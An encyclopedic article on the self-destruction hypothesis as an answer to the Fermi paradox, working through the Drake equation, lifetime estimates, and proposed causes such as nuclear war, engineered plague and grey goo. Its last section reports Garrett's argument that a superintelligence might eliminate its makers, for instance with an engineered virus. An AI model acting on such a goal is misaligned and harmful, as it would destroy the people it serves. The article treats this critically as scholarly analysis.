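# The self-destruction hypothesis as a solution to the Fermi paradox

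## The silent sky and the first claims that civilizations destroy themselves

According to the self-destruction hypothesis, technological civilizations are silent because their own technology soon destroys them. This is one of several answers to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" in 1950, as the historian Charbonneau (2024) recounts in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. Some astronomers prefer the newer name "Great Silence". Ćirković (2009) uses both names in the review *Fermi's Paradox*.

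The Galaxy holds at least 200 billion stars, and *The Drake Equation at 60* (Gertz, 2021) cites an estimate that 74% of the Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are older than the Earth. If civilizations arise at all often, most should have had a long head start on us, and some should have built things that a telescope could detect. Yet in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem noted that radio searches had found nothing, no alien probes had turned up, and astronomers had seen no "miracles", meaning feats of engineering on the scale of stars. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, still has no conclusive evidence of a message.

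### The Drake equation and the meaning of L

The first modern search took place in April 1960, when the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, at two nearby Sun-like stars and heard nothing artificial. In November 1961 a three-day conference on the subject met at the same observatory. To organize its agenda, Drake wrote down what is now called the Drake equation, in which seven factors are multiplied together:

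N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are detectable at one time.
- R* is the number of suitable stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n_e is the average number of planets in each such system on which life could arise.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life does arise.
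- f_i is the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that come to send detectable signals.
- L is the average time, in years, for which a civilization stays detectable.

The factors before L multiply to give a birth rate, the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying that rate by the average lifetime gives the number alive at once, just as a town with ten births a year and an average life of 80 years settles at about 800 people. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), the American astronomer Carl Sagan assumed ten new stars a year, set the next three factors at 1, and gave intelligence and technical civilization one chance in ten each. That makes one new civilization every ten years, so N is L divided by ten.

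That leaves L, for which nobody had any data. Drake initially estimated it at 10,000 years (Vakoch, Dowd and Drake, *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L*, 2015). Writers have also disagreed about what L measures. Gertz gives a narrow reading, the time for which a civilization keeps transmitting to Earth, and a broad one, the life expectancy of the civilization itself. Sagan's definition falls between these, as the time for which a civilization is both interested in interstellar communication and capable of it. Some authors deliberately merge the readings, as Sotos does in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) by treating the "death", "silencing" and "ending" of a civilization as synonyms. This does no harm when counting signals, but it matters a good deal for the self-destruction hypothesis, because a civilization can fall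 silent without dying.

### Which endings are self-destruction

L ends when a civilization's signals stop, for whatever reason. The clearest reason is extinction, which counts as self-destruction only if the species' own technology caused it. An asteroid impact could also shorten L, but it would not be self-destruction. A civilization may also lose its technology permanently while the species survives, for instance after a war that leaves too few people or resources to rebuild. The hypothesis includes this case too if the civilization's own technology caused the loss, since an astronomer elsewhere could not tell it from extinction.

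Temporary collapse is harder to classify, because a society that falls back to farming and recovers a thousand years later is undetectable only for a time. One can add its detectable periods into a single L or count each recovery as a new civilization with a shorter L. N is the same either way, provided that the birth rate in the second case includes the recoveries. *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, a Universe Today article, describes a study of such cycles led by the astrobiologist Celia Blanco. These collapses make signals rarer, but they explain a permanent silence only if every civilization eventually fails to recover.

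A short L is not by itself evidence of catastrophe, because a civilization may lose interest in signalling, or give up the technology for it, without destroying itself, and flourish for another million years. As Vinn notes in the journal *Cosmos and History*, SETI has presupposed that civilizations stay technological for long enough to leave detectable artifacts. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, *Average Lifetime of Technological Civilization*, give rough times of tens to hundreds of years for nuclear war and only "decades", with a question mark, for a civilization that survives but stops trying to communicate.

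The hypothesis requires that civilizations arise often enough for their absence to call for an explanation, and that nearly all of them destroy themselves early with their own technology. The National Space Society puts the deadline at the moment when a civilization would gain "a galactic foothold", since one that has settled many stars is much harder to wipe out and much easier to see.

### Von Hoerner's sum

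The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner put numbers on this idea in a paper in *Science* in 1961, the year of the Green Bank conference. By Lem's account, von Hoerner named four ways a technological era might end: the extinction of all life on the planet, the extinction of higher life only, mental or physical degeneration, and a loss of interest in science and technology. He gave each a probability, which Lem calls arbitrarily chosen, and arrived at an average lifetime of 6,500 years. He assigned 65% of the probability to self-destruction and 35% to the other endings.

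Lem gives those totals but not the separate entries. The table lists the values usually attributed to the paper, and the last column shows probability multiplied by lifetime.

| Ending | Probability | Lifetime (years) | Contribution to the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 | 4,500 |
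| Loss of interest | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| All endings | 100% | | 6,523 |

The entries match Lem's 65%, 35% and 6,500 years. They also fit von Hoerner's most probable age for the first civilization we contact, which Lem reports as 12,000 years. That age is nearly twice the average lifetime because a civilization that lasts 30,000 years is a thousand times more likely to exist at any given moment than one that lasts 30. An observer will on average find a civilization halfway through its life, so the expected age of one that exists now is the average of the squared lifetimes divided by twice the average lifetime. With the values in the table, this is about 11,900 years.

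The two destructive endings have a combined probability of 65% but contribute only 23 of the 6,523 years, about a third of one percent. Even if every civilization that destroyed itself lasted a full century, the contribution would be only 65 years. How quickly civilizations destroy themselves therefore has little effect on the average, which comes almost entirely from the degeneration and boredom endings. Removing self-destruction from the model and dividing its probability proportionally between the other two endings raises the average to about 18,600 years. In von Hoerner's own sum, then, self-destruction shortens L by a factor of slightly less than three.

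If civilizations lasted an average of 6,500 years, neighbouring ones would be about 1,000 light-years apart, and a question would wait 2,000 years for its answer. That distance is enough to explain why a search of two stars found nothing. At Sagan's rate of one new civilization every ten years, the Galaxy would still contain about 650 at any time. Von Hoerner thought that where several civilizations happened to arise close together, they could exchange experience, survive longer and draw in others. Sagan reports that von Hoerner believed ways to avoid self-destruction would be among the main contents of the first interstellar messages.

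Lem found von Hoerner's 65% estimate naive because it relied on planets everywhere repeating the course of the twentieth century, in which two hostile blocs came out of a world war at the same time and both acquired the bomb. Lem thought this an accident of the 1940s. On another planet, a single power might get the weapon first and unite the world, perhaps brutally, so that mutual destruction never became a threat. He thought von Hoerner was dressing "modern man's anxieties" in "the masks of cosmic universality". He also objected that a statistical law must leave some long-lived exceptions. The historian Charbonneau similarly argues that early SETI researchers projected their fears for the Earth onto the sky, and notes that Drake presented the equation less than a year before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such fears do not make the estimate wrong, but it was based on one planet in one decade.

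### Sagan and Shklovskii on lifetimes

Sagan answered von Hoerner in the 1963 paper, conceding a "sober possibility" that L for the Earth would be a matter of decades. But he thought almost all the danger came at the start. A civilization either destroys itself within about a hundred years of becoming able to communicate, or learns to live with itself, after which it is unlikely to destroy itself and may last more than a hundred million years. The Galaxy would hold fewer than ten civilizations at a time if all of them took the first path, and more than ten million if all took the second.

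Sagan then supposed that at least a few percent of civilizations escape self-destruction, natural catastrophe and loss of interest. Averaging over all civilizations, he got an L of about ten million years and a million civilizations in the Galaxy today. His L is some 1,500 times von Hoerner's, even though his assumption allows well over nine in ten civilizations to fail. The two men disagreed much less about the share that perish than about how long the rest last, and in both calculations the result depends mainly on the survivors. Von Hoerner assumed that survivors last tens of thousands of years and Sagan that they last as long as stars, but neither had any evidence for his figure.

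In 1966 Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii appeared as joint authors of *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. Sagan had taken a translation of an earlier book by Shklovskii and roughly doubled its length, so a sentence in it does not necessarily express both men's views. Charbonneau credits Sagan with raising the question in the book of whether technical civilizations "tend to destroy themselves" soon after they become capable of interstellar radio communication. The 1963 paper shows which answer he leaned toward.

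Shklovskii had earlier been more pessimistic. Before the joint book came out, Lem listed him with von Hoerner and the radio engineer Ronald Bracewell among those who accepted that civilizations are short-lived compared with stars, and who leaned toward an average lifetime below 20,000 years. In 1965 Shklovskii wrote that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization", any one of which might prove fatal, and gave as an example a crisis caused by the creation of artificial intelligent beings. A passage in the joint book is more hopeful about such beings, describing them as able to improve themselves and probably live much longer than humans.

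### Von Hoerner's second answer

Twelve years after the *Science* paper, von Hoerner no longer used destruction to explain the silence. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) set L at 100,000 years and called the figure "just a free guess". With two billion habitable planets in the Galaxy and five billion years since the first intelligence could have arisen, this gives 40,000 civilizations about 500 light-years apart. About half should be more advanced than ours. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that an advanced civilization would capture all the light of its star and would have to give it off as infrared heat. Astronomers had by then found about a dozen infrared stars, all with natural explanations, and von Hoerner asked, "Where is everybody?"

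Von Hoerner mentioned in passing two possible answers, that other civilizations keep us in a kind of zoo and stay out of sight, and that we see their works without recognizing them. He thought three other answers were more likely. Life or intelligence may be rare. Civilizations may turn to other interests before they can act across interstellar distances. Or technology may lead every civilization into crises so severe that only heavily stabilized societies survive, and by then they are too sober to want any great enterprise. His "personal feeling" was that the answer combined stabilization on the technical side with a change of interest, both probably forced by a series of crises.

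Self-destruction is one of those crises, along with population growth, genetic decline once medicine has weakened natural selection, and final stagnation. "Many civilizations may terminate here", von Hoerner wrote of the first, hectic phase. The civilizations that survive matter more to the argument, because the same dangers have shaped them all. This argument is cleverer than the 1961 calculation because it doesn't require every civilization to be destroyed. The reckless ones die out, and the survivors are all quiet. But it requires an assumption at least as bold, that no stable society ever becomes curious or ambitious again.

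The hypothesis also requires the crises to be universal. Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that they arise in such a "natural, predictable" way that emerging civilizations in general should meet them. His leading example was population growth. World population had grown faster than exponentially for centuries, and the curve that best fitted the data reached infinity in 2026. Von Hoerner expected some drastic change within a few decades to prevent this, through either great effort or great suffering. Instead, the growth rate fell decade after decade without a collapse, so the predicted crisis did not occur even on Earth.

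### Shklovskii's reversal

Soviet researchers were meanwhile discussing the same question as the absence of "cosmic wonders", Shklovskii's term for intelligent activity on a scale large enough for astronomers to observe from afar. A chapter in Kaplan's collection *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), translated from a Moscow volume of 1969, considered three explanations. Civilizations might all be at the same early stage, but stars and planets differ too much in age for that. They might be short-lived, but then every one of them would have to perish early, a "monstrous determinism" that the chapter described as very hard to accept. Or they might be rare, but to explain a total absence of wonders they would have to be so rare that the Earth was unique.

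In the mid-1970s Shklovskii accepted that last conclusion. He argued that if there are no wonders and the universe is silent, then nobody is out there, and our civilization may be the only one. He took this view although he had helped organize conferences on the subject and had taken part in the 1971 Soviet-American meeting at the Byurakan observatory in Armenia. The Russian newspaper supplement НГ-Наука (2021) describes the indignation at this "apostasy" and reports that Shklovskii later called the earlier hopes "adolescent optimism".

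Shklovskii's argument from uniqueness is a rival to the self-destruction hypothesis, although what he wrote about fatal crises in 1965 makes his reversal easy to mistake for a conversion to it. If no other civilization ever arose, none destroyed itself, and the silence is not evidence of how long a technological civilization can last.

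## How short civilizations' lives must be to explain the silence

If other civilizations did arise, the silence limits how long they last. The simplest form of that limit comes from the Drake equation, in which the number of civilizations, N, is proportional to their average lifetime, L, at a fixed birth rate. Halving L therefore halves N, which doubles the volume of space around each civilization. The distance between neighbours grows only as the cube root of that volume, so it is proportional to L^(−1/3).

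Von Hoerner used this rule in 1973 to calculate that neighbouring civilizations would be 500 light-years apart if L were 100,000 years. He pointed out that an error of a factor of 1,000 in L would change the distance by only a factor of ten. The rule assumes neighbours in every direction, but the Galaxy is a thin disc. Prantzos (2020) showed in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* that with fewer than about 1,000 civilizations, the typical distance between them exceeds the thickness of the disc and varies inversely with the square root of L.

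Suppose one civilization appears every ten years, the rate Sagan assumed and the highest in Prantzos's model. If civilizations last a million years, there are 100,000 of them at any one time, about 700 light-years apart. If they last only 1,000 years, there are 100, about 8,000 light-years apart, and each is gone long before its first signal reaches a neighbour.

Extinct civilizations could still be detectable. Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues (2018), in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*, treated each civilization's transmissions as a shell of radiation that keeps travelling outward after the sender has died. They found that the average number of shells crossing the Earth at any moment equals N, however short L is. In the example, 100 signals would be passing over us now, nearly all from extinct senders. This holds only if civilizations transmit in all directions, and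 we would still need receivers sensitive enough to detect the signals.

### The 5,000-year limit

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, put a number on the limit. They write the Drake equation as

N = N_EH × f × L / L_s

where N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, f is the probability that such a planet produces a technological civilization, and L_s is the time for which the planet can support life. They set N_EH at one million and L_s at five billion years, which gives N = f × L / 5,000 years. If every planet produces one civilization (f = 1), a new one appears somewhere in the Galaxy every 5,000 years, and N is at most 1 only if L is at most 5,000 years.

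Rahvar and Rouhani defend f = 1 by arguing that evolution tends toward complexity and will eventually produce technological intelligence, but they call the assumption optimistic. If only one planet in a hundred produces a civilization (f = 0.01), the limit rises to 500,000 years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. The limit also depends on the number of planets, for which they consider anything from 100,000 to ten million plausible.

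| Earth-like planets | Longest L for N ≤ 1 if f = 1 (years) | Longest L for N ≤ 1 if f = 0.01 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 |

With von Hoerner's figure of two billion habitable planets, the limit at f = 1 would be two and a half years, and our own civilization has already lasted longer than that.

N = 1 does not sharply separate an empty Galaxy from an inhabited one. Prantzos reads a value below 1 as the share of the time in which the Galaxy contains a civilization. If one appears every 5,000 years and lasts 1,000, N is 0.2 and the Galaxy is empty about four-fifths of the time. If civilizations arise at random, an average of 1 still leaves a 37% chance that none exists at a given moment. Even a complete census that found nobody else would rule out only averages above 3 at the usual 95% confidence level.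 With one new civilization every 5,000 years, that means ruling out only an average lifetime, L, above 15,000 years.

### What the silence rules out

Nobody has counted the civilizations in the galaxy. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) gives an example in which one civilization appears every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, but the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away and plausibly beyond the reach of our searches. Silence therefore does not show that N, the number of civilizations now in the galaxy, is at most 1.

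Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimated how likely we were to have heard from another civilization by now. They assumed 65 years of listening and a detection limit of 500 light-years, which includes about two million stars. In their main example, where a fifth of stars have a habitable planet and the average "space age" lasts 1,000 years, the chance that a signal has reached us is 23%. In a variant where intelligent life rarely dies out, contact could be close to certain with a 1,000-year space age, but its chance is at most 43% with a 100-year one.

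Spahn and Teufl tried 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. The median chance of contact was under 42%, and under 6% when planets took about as long as the Earth to produce technology. So the silence is unsurprising over much of the range. But they drew the average length of a civilization's space age from between 10 and 10,000 years, so they partly assumed short lives.

Rahvar and Rouhani also give a second, longer timescale, for contact between civilizations that exist at the same time. In a disc with a radius of 30,000 light-years, N civilizations are typically 30,000/√N light-years apart. At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey between them takes 300,000/√N years, or about 200,000 years when N is 2. Their conclusions use a rounder figure of 100,000 years, which is also about the time light takes to cross the Galaxy. This figure is reasonable because N rises with the lifetime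 L. At f = 1, lifetime and travel time are equal at about 77,000 years, when the Galaxy would hold 15 civilizations.

Civilizations that last between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap and still never find each other, and Rahvar and Rouhani accept that such lifetimes are "fully consistent" with the silence. This largely undermines the 5,000-year limit. By their own argument, the silence is evidence only against lifetimes well above 100,000 years, and only if f is close to 1.

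We see each part of the Galaxy at a single moment in its past, so it is a mistake to expect signals now from every civilization that broadcast within the past 100,000 years. Balbi and Ćirković (2021) explain in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* that a signal can be reaching us now only if its travel time lies between the time since transmission stopped and the time since it began. If a civilization 20,000 light-years away started transmitting 50,000 years ago and stopped after 5,000 years, its last signal passed the Earth 25,000 years ago. At f = 1, twenty civilizations would have appeared in the past 100,000 years, but if each lasted 5,000 years, only one signal on average would be crossing the Earth today.

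A short lifetime, L, does not reduce the number of civilizations that have ever existed. In Crawford's example, ten billion have arisen and died out, about one for every ten stars. Crawford thinks that so many would have had ample opportunity to visit the Solar System, and suspects that civilizations have always been rare. The self-destruction hypothesis answers this objection only if civilizations' lives are too short for interstellar travel, not just too short to overlap.

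### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

How long a civilization lasts depends on its hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that it ends, given that it has survived so far. In an example from von Hoerner's 1973 paper, weapons become obsolete about every seven years, and each change may upset the balance of power. If each change carries a 10% chance of war, the chance of unbroken peace after n changes is 0.9ⁿ. War becomes more likely than not after 6.6 changes, or 46 years. The average wait for war is ten changes, or 70 years, and only about three civilizations in ten million would get through 1,000 years without one.

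Von Hoerner offered the 10% as an illustration, and a war would not necessarily end a civilization. The 53 years since then without a nuclear war are only weak evidence against his figure, because even at that rate there would be nearly an even chance of going that long without one. A far smaller risk would be enough to meet even the 5,000-year limit. If the annual risk is constant, the average lifetime in years is one divided by that risk, so an L of 5,000 years corresponds to a risk of 0.02% a year, or about one in 700 at each change of weapons.

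Whether the annual risk of self-destruction stays constant matters at least as much as its size. At a constant 0.02% a year, about two civilizations in a billion survive for 100,000 years. But the risk may fall once a civilization has survived its early crises, as Sagan supposed when he put nearly all of it in the first century. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) studies a more gradual decline, in which expected remaining life is proportional to present age and the annual risk is therefore inversely proportional to age. If a civilization can always expect to last as long again as it already has, its risk is 2% a year at age 100 and 0.02% at age 10,000. Of those that reach 100 years, one in a million reaches 100,000, whereas practically none would at a constant 2%.

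Balbi and Grimaldi apply this rule to transmissions but not to survival, reasoning that anyone who has powered a transmitter for a long time can probably keep doing so. The average risk of extinction could fall over time even if no civilization became safer. If some civilizations were more fragile than others from the start, they would tend to die out first, leaving the sturdier ones.

### Why the average misleads

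If 99% of civilizations lasted 100 years and 1% lasted 100 million, the average lifetime would be about a million years. If one civilization arose every ten years, the Galaxy would hold about 100,000 at a time, and all but ten or so would be long-lived. It would hold the same number if every civilization lasted a million years. Balbi and Grimaldi warn that lifetimes could vary so widely that their average "may not be descriptive at all".

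The same imbalance affects what we could detect. Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures, or observable traces of technology, with durations spread evenly across orders of magnitude up to a billion years. Those detectable from Earth today were mostly very long-lived. That result depends on how common long durations are. A declining hazard produces more long-lived technosignatures, but not necessarily enough to dominate detections. With the declining hazard described above and a minimum duration of one year, Balbi and Grimaldi found a 95% chance that a detected signal would last less than 20 years in total.

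Sagan's *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* uses an average L of ten million years, nearly all of which comes from the few percent of civilizations that survive. He thought the survivors' technology could cope with geological upheaval and perhaps the death of their sun. Using this average to find N is correct because N depends on lifetimes only through their mean.

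Sagan also noted that L might depend on N, since a civilization with many flourishing neighbours would be unlikely to stop communicating. He didn't calculate this effect, which would also give civilizations in a nearly empty Galaxy less reason to keep communicating. If each of his million civilizations launched one ship a year, an average star would receive a visit every 100,000 years, and he considered it likely that the Earth had received at least one in historical times. Self-destruction at the rate he allowed therefore does not explain the silence.

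### Lifetime and reach

Long-lived civilizations matter even more if they travel. In Prantzos's model, each civilization expands at a steady speed, so the volume it reaches grows as the cube of its age. Because N is also proportional to L, the share of the Galaxy that civilizations can reach grows as L to the fourth power, or as L cubed once the expanding spheres are wider than the disc is thick. In his simulations, civilizations expanded at a thousandth of the speed of light. Raising their number from 10 to 1,000 multiplied the volume covered by 100, while lengthening L from 100,000 years to ten million multiplied it by about 10,000.

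Prantzos concluded that at realistic speeds, below a hundredth of the speed of light, civilizations would need more than about a million years to fill the Galaxy, however many there were. The absence of visitors is therefore puzzling only if civilizations' lifetime, L, exceeds about a million years, some 200 times Rahvar and Rouhani's 5,000 years. Prantzos assumed that civilizations expand steadily outward. If settlers wandered at random instead, the volume they reached would grow only as L to the power 1.5.

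He also gave all civilizations similar lifetimes. When lifetimes are unequal, the average is an even worse guide to how far civilizations can travel than to how many there are. In the 99-to-1 example, at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilization that dies after a century can travel only a tenth of a light-year, while one that lasts 100 million years can travel 100,000 light-years, far enough to cross the Galaxy.

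### Collapse and recovery

These calculations assume that each civilization begins and ends only once. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates civilizations that collapse and rebuild. It takes ten scenarios for Earth's next 1,000 years and runs each one 200 times. In the model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources year by year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of its original stock. Its duty cycle is the share of time it is active, and multiplying this by 1,000 years gives an effective L.

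The table shows seven of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Description | Duty cycle | Effective L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Stable, egalitarian, abundant resources | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Out of Eden | Coexistence with nature and machines | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Transhumanism | Post-biological society | 0.99 | 990 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | 0.91 | 910 |
| Ouroboros | Repeated collapse and regrowth | 0.87 | 870 |
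| Restoration | Society rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 0.57 | 570 |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, ecologically constrained society | 0.38 | 380 |

Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, but Blanco and colleagues had given them no resource depletion or random disasters. They chose the parameters to fit the stories rather than deriving them from data.

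Low duty cycles reduce N too little to explain the silence, although Blanco and colleagues suggest they may. Cutting L from 1,000 years to 380 reduces N by a factor of 2.6 and, by the cube-root rule, increases the distance between neighbours by less than 40%. A longer simulation would lower the duty cycle somewhat in the worst case, Living with the Land. That scenario starts with enough resources for 240 years, but each recovery restores only 24 years' worth and follows a century of dormancy, so over many cycles the active share would approach 19%. This would still reduce N only fivefold, while the uncertainty in the number of habitable planets alone covers a factor of 100.

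Some traces would also outlast the gaps between a civilization's active periods. The refrigerant CFC-12 stays in the Earth's atmosphere for about 140 years, longer than the century of dormancy in the Living with the Land scenario, and carbon tetrafluoride lasts for about 50,000 years. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that if many technosignatures persist for millennia after a collapse, the fragility of civilizations becomes a weaker explanation for the silence.

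## The proposed causes: nuclear war, engineered plague, nanotechnology and AI

A cause of self-destruction can explain the silence only if it ends a civilization permanently, acts before that civilization settles other worlds, and leaves nothing we would have noticed by now. Writers on the subject most often propose nuclear war, engineered plague, runaway nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) uses the Earth as a test case to work out what such disasters would look like from another star.

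### Nuclear war

A nuclear war would kill mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. One of the more pessimistic estimates is that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which might leave nearly three billion alive. The American research institute RAND concluded in May 2025, in a report quoted by The Sociable, that neither nuclear weapons nor pathogens could plausibly cause human extinction unless someone was trying to cause it. Survivors could rebuild, so a nuclear war seems more likely to interrupt a civilization's signals than to end them.

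The timing fits the hypothesis better. Humans built the atomic bomb in 1945, twelve years before the first satellite, and still have no self-supporting settlement beyond Earth. But settlement might not end the danger. Stevens and colleagues point out that a spacefaring civilization would control far more energy than nuclear weapons release, and could redirect asteroids at its enemies.

To estimate what an observer would see, they supposed that most of the world's warheads exploded, releasing as much energy as about six billion tonnes of TNT. The gamma-ray flash would last milliseconds. Only an observer within about eight times the Earth-Sun distance of the explosions would see it as brightly as a known gamma-ray burst 130 million light-years away. For the flash to look that bright from even the nearest star, the weapons would have to release about a billion times more energy.

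The aftermath of a nuclear war may be easier to detect than the explosions. Radioactive fallout would ionize the upper atmosphere and make the green glow of its oxygen about ten times brighter for several years, and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would destroy much of the ozone layer. Both changes could show up in the planet's spectrum. But dust and smoke would obscure them for a decade or so, and an asteroid impact can also make an atmosphere dusty. An astronomer would therefore need to detect several of these signs in quick succession, within about five years of the war.

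### Engineered plague and Schneier's argument

A natural epidemic tends to limit itself because the disease spreads less easily as hosts become scarce. An engineered one might not, but extinction would still be hard to cause. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, about as many as live in Germany. The RAND report therefore gives some weight to combinations, in which a pathogen need not be so lethal because other attacks kill the survivors.

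Engineered plague is a serious candidate because it might take very few people to cause one. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, a blog post of December 2022, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that technology keeps raising the damage an attack can do, and that attack develops faster than defence. Eventually, he argued, a small group will be able to destroy the whole species, and "if they can, sooner or later they will". He offered this as a possible explanation of the Fermi paradox.

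The argument depends more on how many people can make such a weapon than on how malicious they are. Suppose that each of them has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it. With a thousand such people, a civilization would last a million years on average. With ten million, it would last a century. The argument also doesn't require hostile blocs of the kind that Lem considered an accident of the 1940s.

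The weak point of Schneier's argument is its assumption that defence always lags behind attack. One of his readers replied that many people work, mostly unnoticed, to prevent such disasters. If vaccines, detection and control of materials improve as fast as access to the weapon spreads, the annual risk need not rise. Distance between settlements in space would also help, since a pathogen cannot cross space without a ship. The argument therefore explains the silence only if dangerous knowledge spreads widely before people settle beyond their home planet.

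An observer at another star could detect a plague by the gases from rotting bodies. These include methanethiol, a sulphur gas with no known non-biological source. Sunlight would soon break it down, producing ethane among other things. Stevens and colleagues calculated that if only humans died, the extra ethane and methane would be detectable for about a year, or less if scavengers ate the dead. If an agent killed every animal, about a hundred times as much matter would decay, and it would release gases for some 30 years, making them much easier to detect.

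### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might consume living matter. This "grey goo" would destroy the biosphere, leaving less chance of recovery than a war or a plague. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that such machines could convert a quarter of the Earth's biomass within weeks, though the same analysis suggests that they would give off enough heat to alert defenders. Drexler later co-wrote a paper arguing that an accidental outbreak is easy to avoid, because a factory run by a central computer would be safer and probably more efficient than free-roaming replicators. Someone could still release replicators deliberately as a weapon.

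Nanotechnology is also an awkward candidate because the disaster must happen before a civilization settles other worlds, and machines that copy themselves from local materials would help it do so. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that self-replicating technology may arrive before interstellar propulsion and would greatly speed up industry in space. A civilization would have to lose control of its replicators after inventing them but before using them to spread.

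The remains would last longer than those of a war or a plague. Stevens and colleagues pictured a planet covered in dunes of identical tiny grains, which rain and rivers would take several thousand years to wash into the sea. Such a surface brightens when lit from directly behind the observer, as the Moon does by about 40% near full. This would be very hard to see because a planet like the Earth reflects roughly a ten-billionth of its star's light, so a 40% change in the planet's brightness would hardly alter the total.

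### Pollution, debris and the chance of finding remains

Stevens and colleagues also considered a civilization that drops spent nuclear fuel into its star. The rare element praseodymium might then appear in the star's spectrum, most clearly in stars more than 1.5 times as massive as the Sun, where currents would not carry the element as deep. Enough foreign material could also cool the star's surface and shift its habitable zone, but the study they cite for this effect considered about ten Earth masses of material.

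Industrial gases are easier to detect. The James Webb Space Telescope could in principle detect chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at ten times their level on Earth. If a planet had long-lived CFCs but no short-lived ones, its inhabitants would have stopped producing them, either because their industry had collapsed or because they had banned the gases.

Colliding satellites could set off a chain reaction that surrounds a planet with a ring of debris. The debris would more likely confine a civilization to its planet for a time than kill it. At the extreme, a civilization might blow its planet apart, which would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in several days.

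| Catastrophe | Possible trace | How long it is detectable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Green airglow, ozone loss, dust | Up to 5 years | An impact also raises dust |
| Engineered plague | Ethane and methane | 1 to 30 years | Brief unless all animals die |
| Grey goo | Dust and artificial sand | Over 1,000 years | Very small change in brightness |
| Waste in the star | Unusual elements | Over 100,000 years | The civilization may be alive |
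| Air pollution | CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | The civilization may be alive |
| Orbital debris | Ring around the planet | Up to 100,000 years | Too faint for telescopes in 2015 |
| Destruction of the planet | Flash, then a ring around the star | Days for the flash, up to 100,000 years for the ring | Debris looks natural |

The longest-lasting traces are mostly poor evidence that a civilization died, because a living one could produce them too. Even these traces would be rare. If one civilization somewhere in the Galaxy destroyed itself every ten years and its traces lasted 100,000 years, there would be 10,000 cases at any time, or one for every 20 million stars. If the traces lasted five years, there would be an average of half a case in the entire Galaxy. Stevens and colleagues expected the Webb telescope to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets mainly around small stars within about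 33 light-years, a region with only a few hundred stars. Our failure to find ruins is therefore almost no evidence against self-destruction.

### Garrett's argument about AI

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as an explanation for the Fermi paradox in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Galaxy and that all of them develop AI early on, followed by superintelligence, which far surpasses its makers. He argues that even before superintelligence, rival groups will use AI as a weapon, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A superintelligence might later see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and eliminate them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

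A species living on several planets could survive the loss of one and learn from it. But Garrett argues that a civilization will usually develop AI before it settles other planets. Progress in AI depends mainly on computing, and each advance can speed up the next, while settlers have to overcome limits of energy, materials and biology. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If AI destroys nearly every civilization in that interval, a civilization can communicate for only about 100 to 200 years.

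Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes 0.1 a year for the product of the three astronomical factors and an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the next three. That makes one new civilization per century, so N is about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilizations in the Galaxy at a time. Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but much longer lifetimes would be too. At the same birth rate, an L of 5,000 years would give 50 civilizations, typically some 4,000 light-years apart, and we could easily have missed them all. If the biological factors are many orders of magnitude smaller, as Garrett says biologists suggest, the Galaxy would be nearly empty whether or not AI destroys civilizations.

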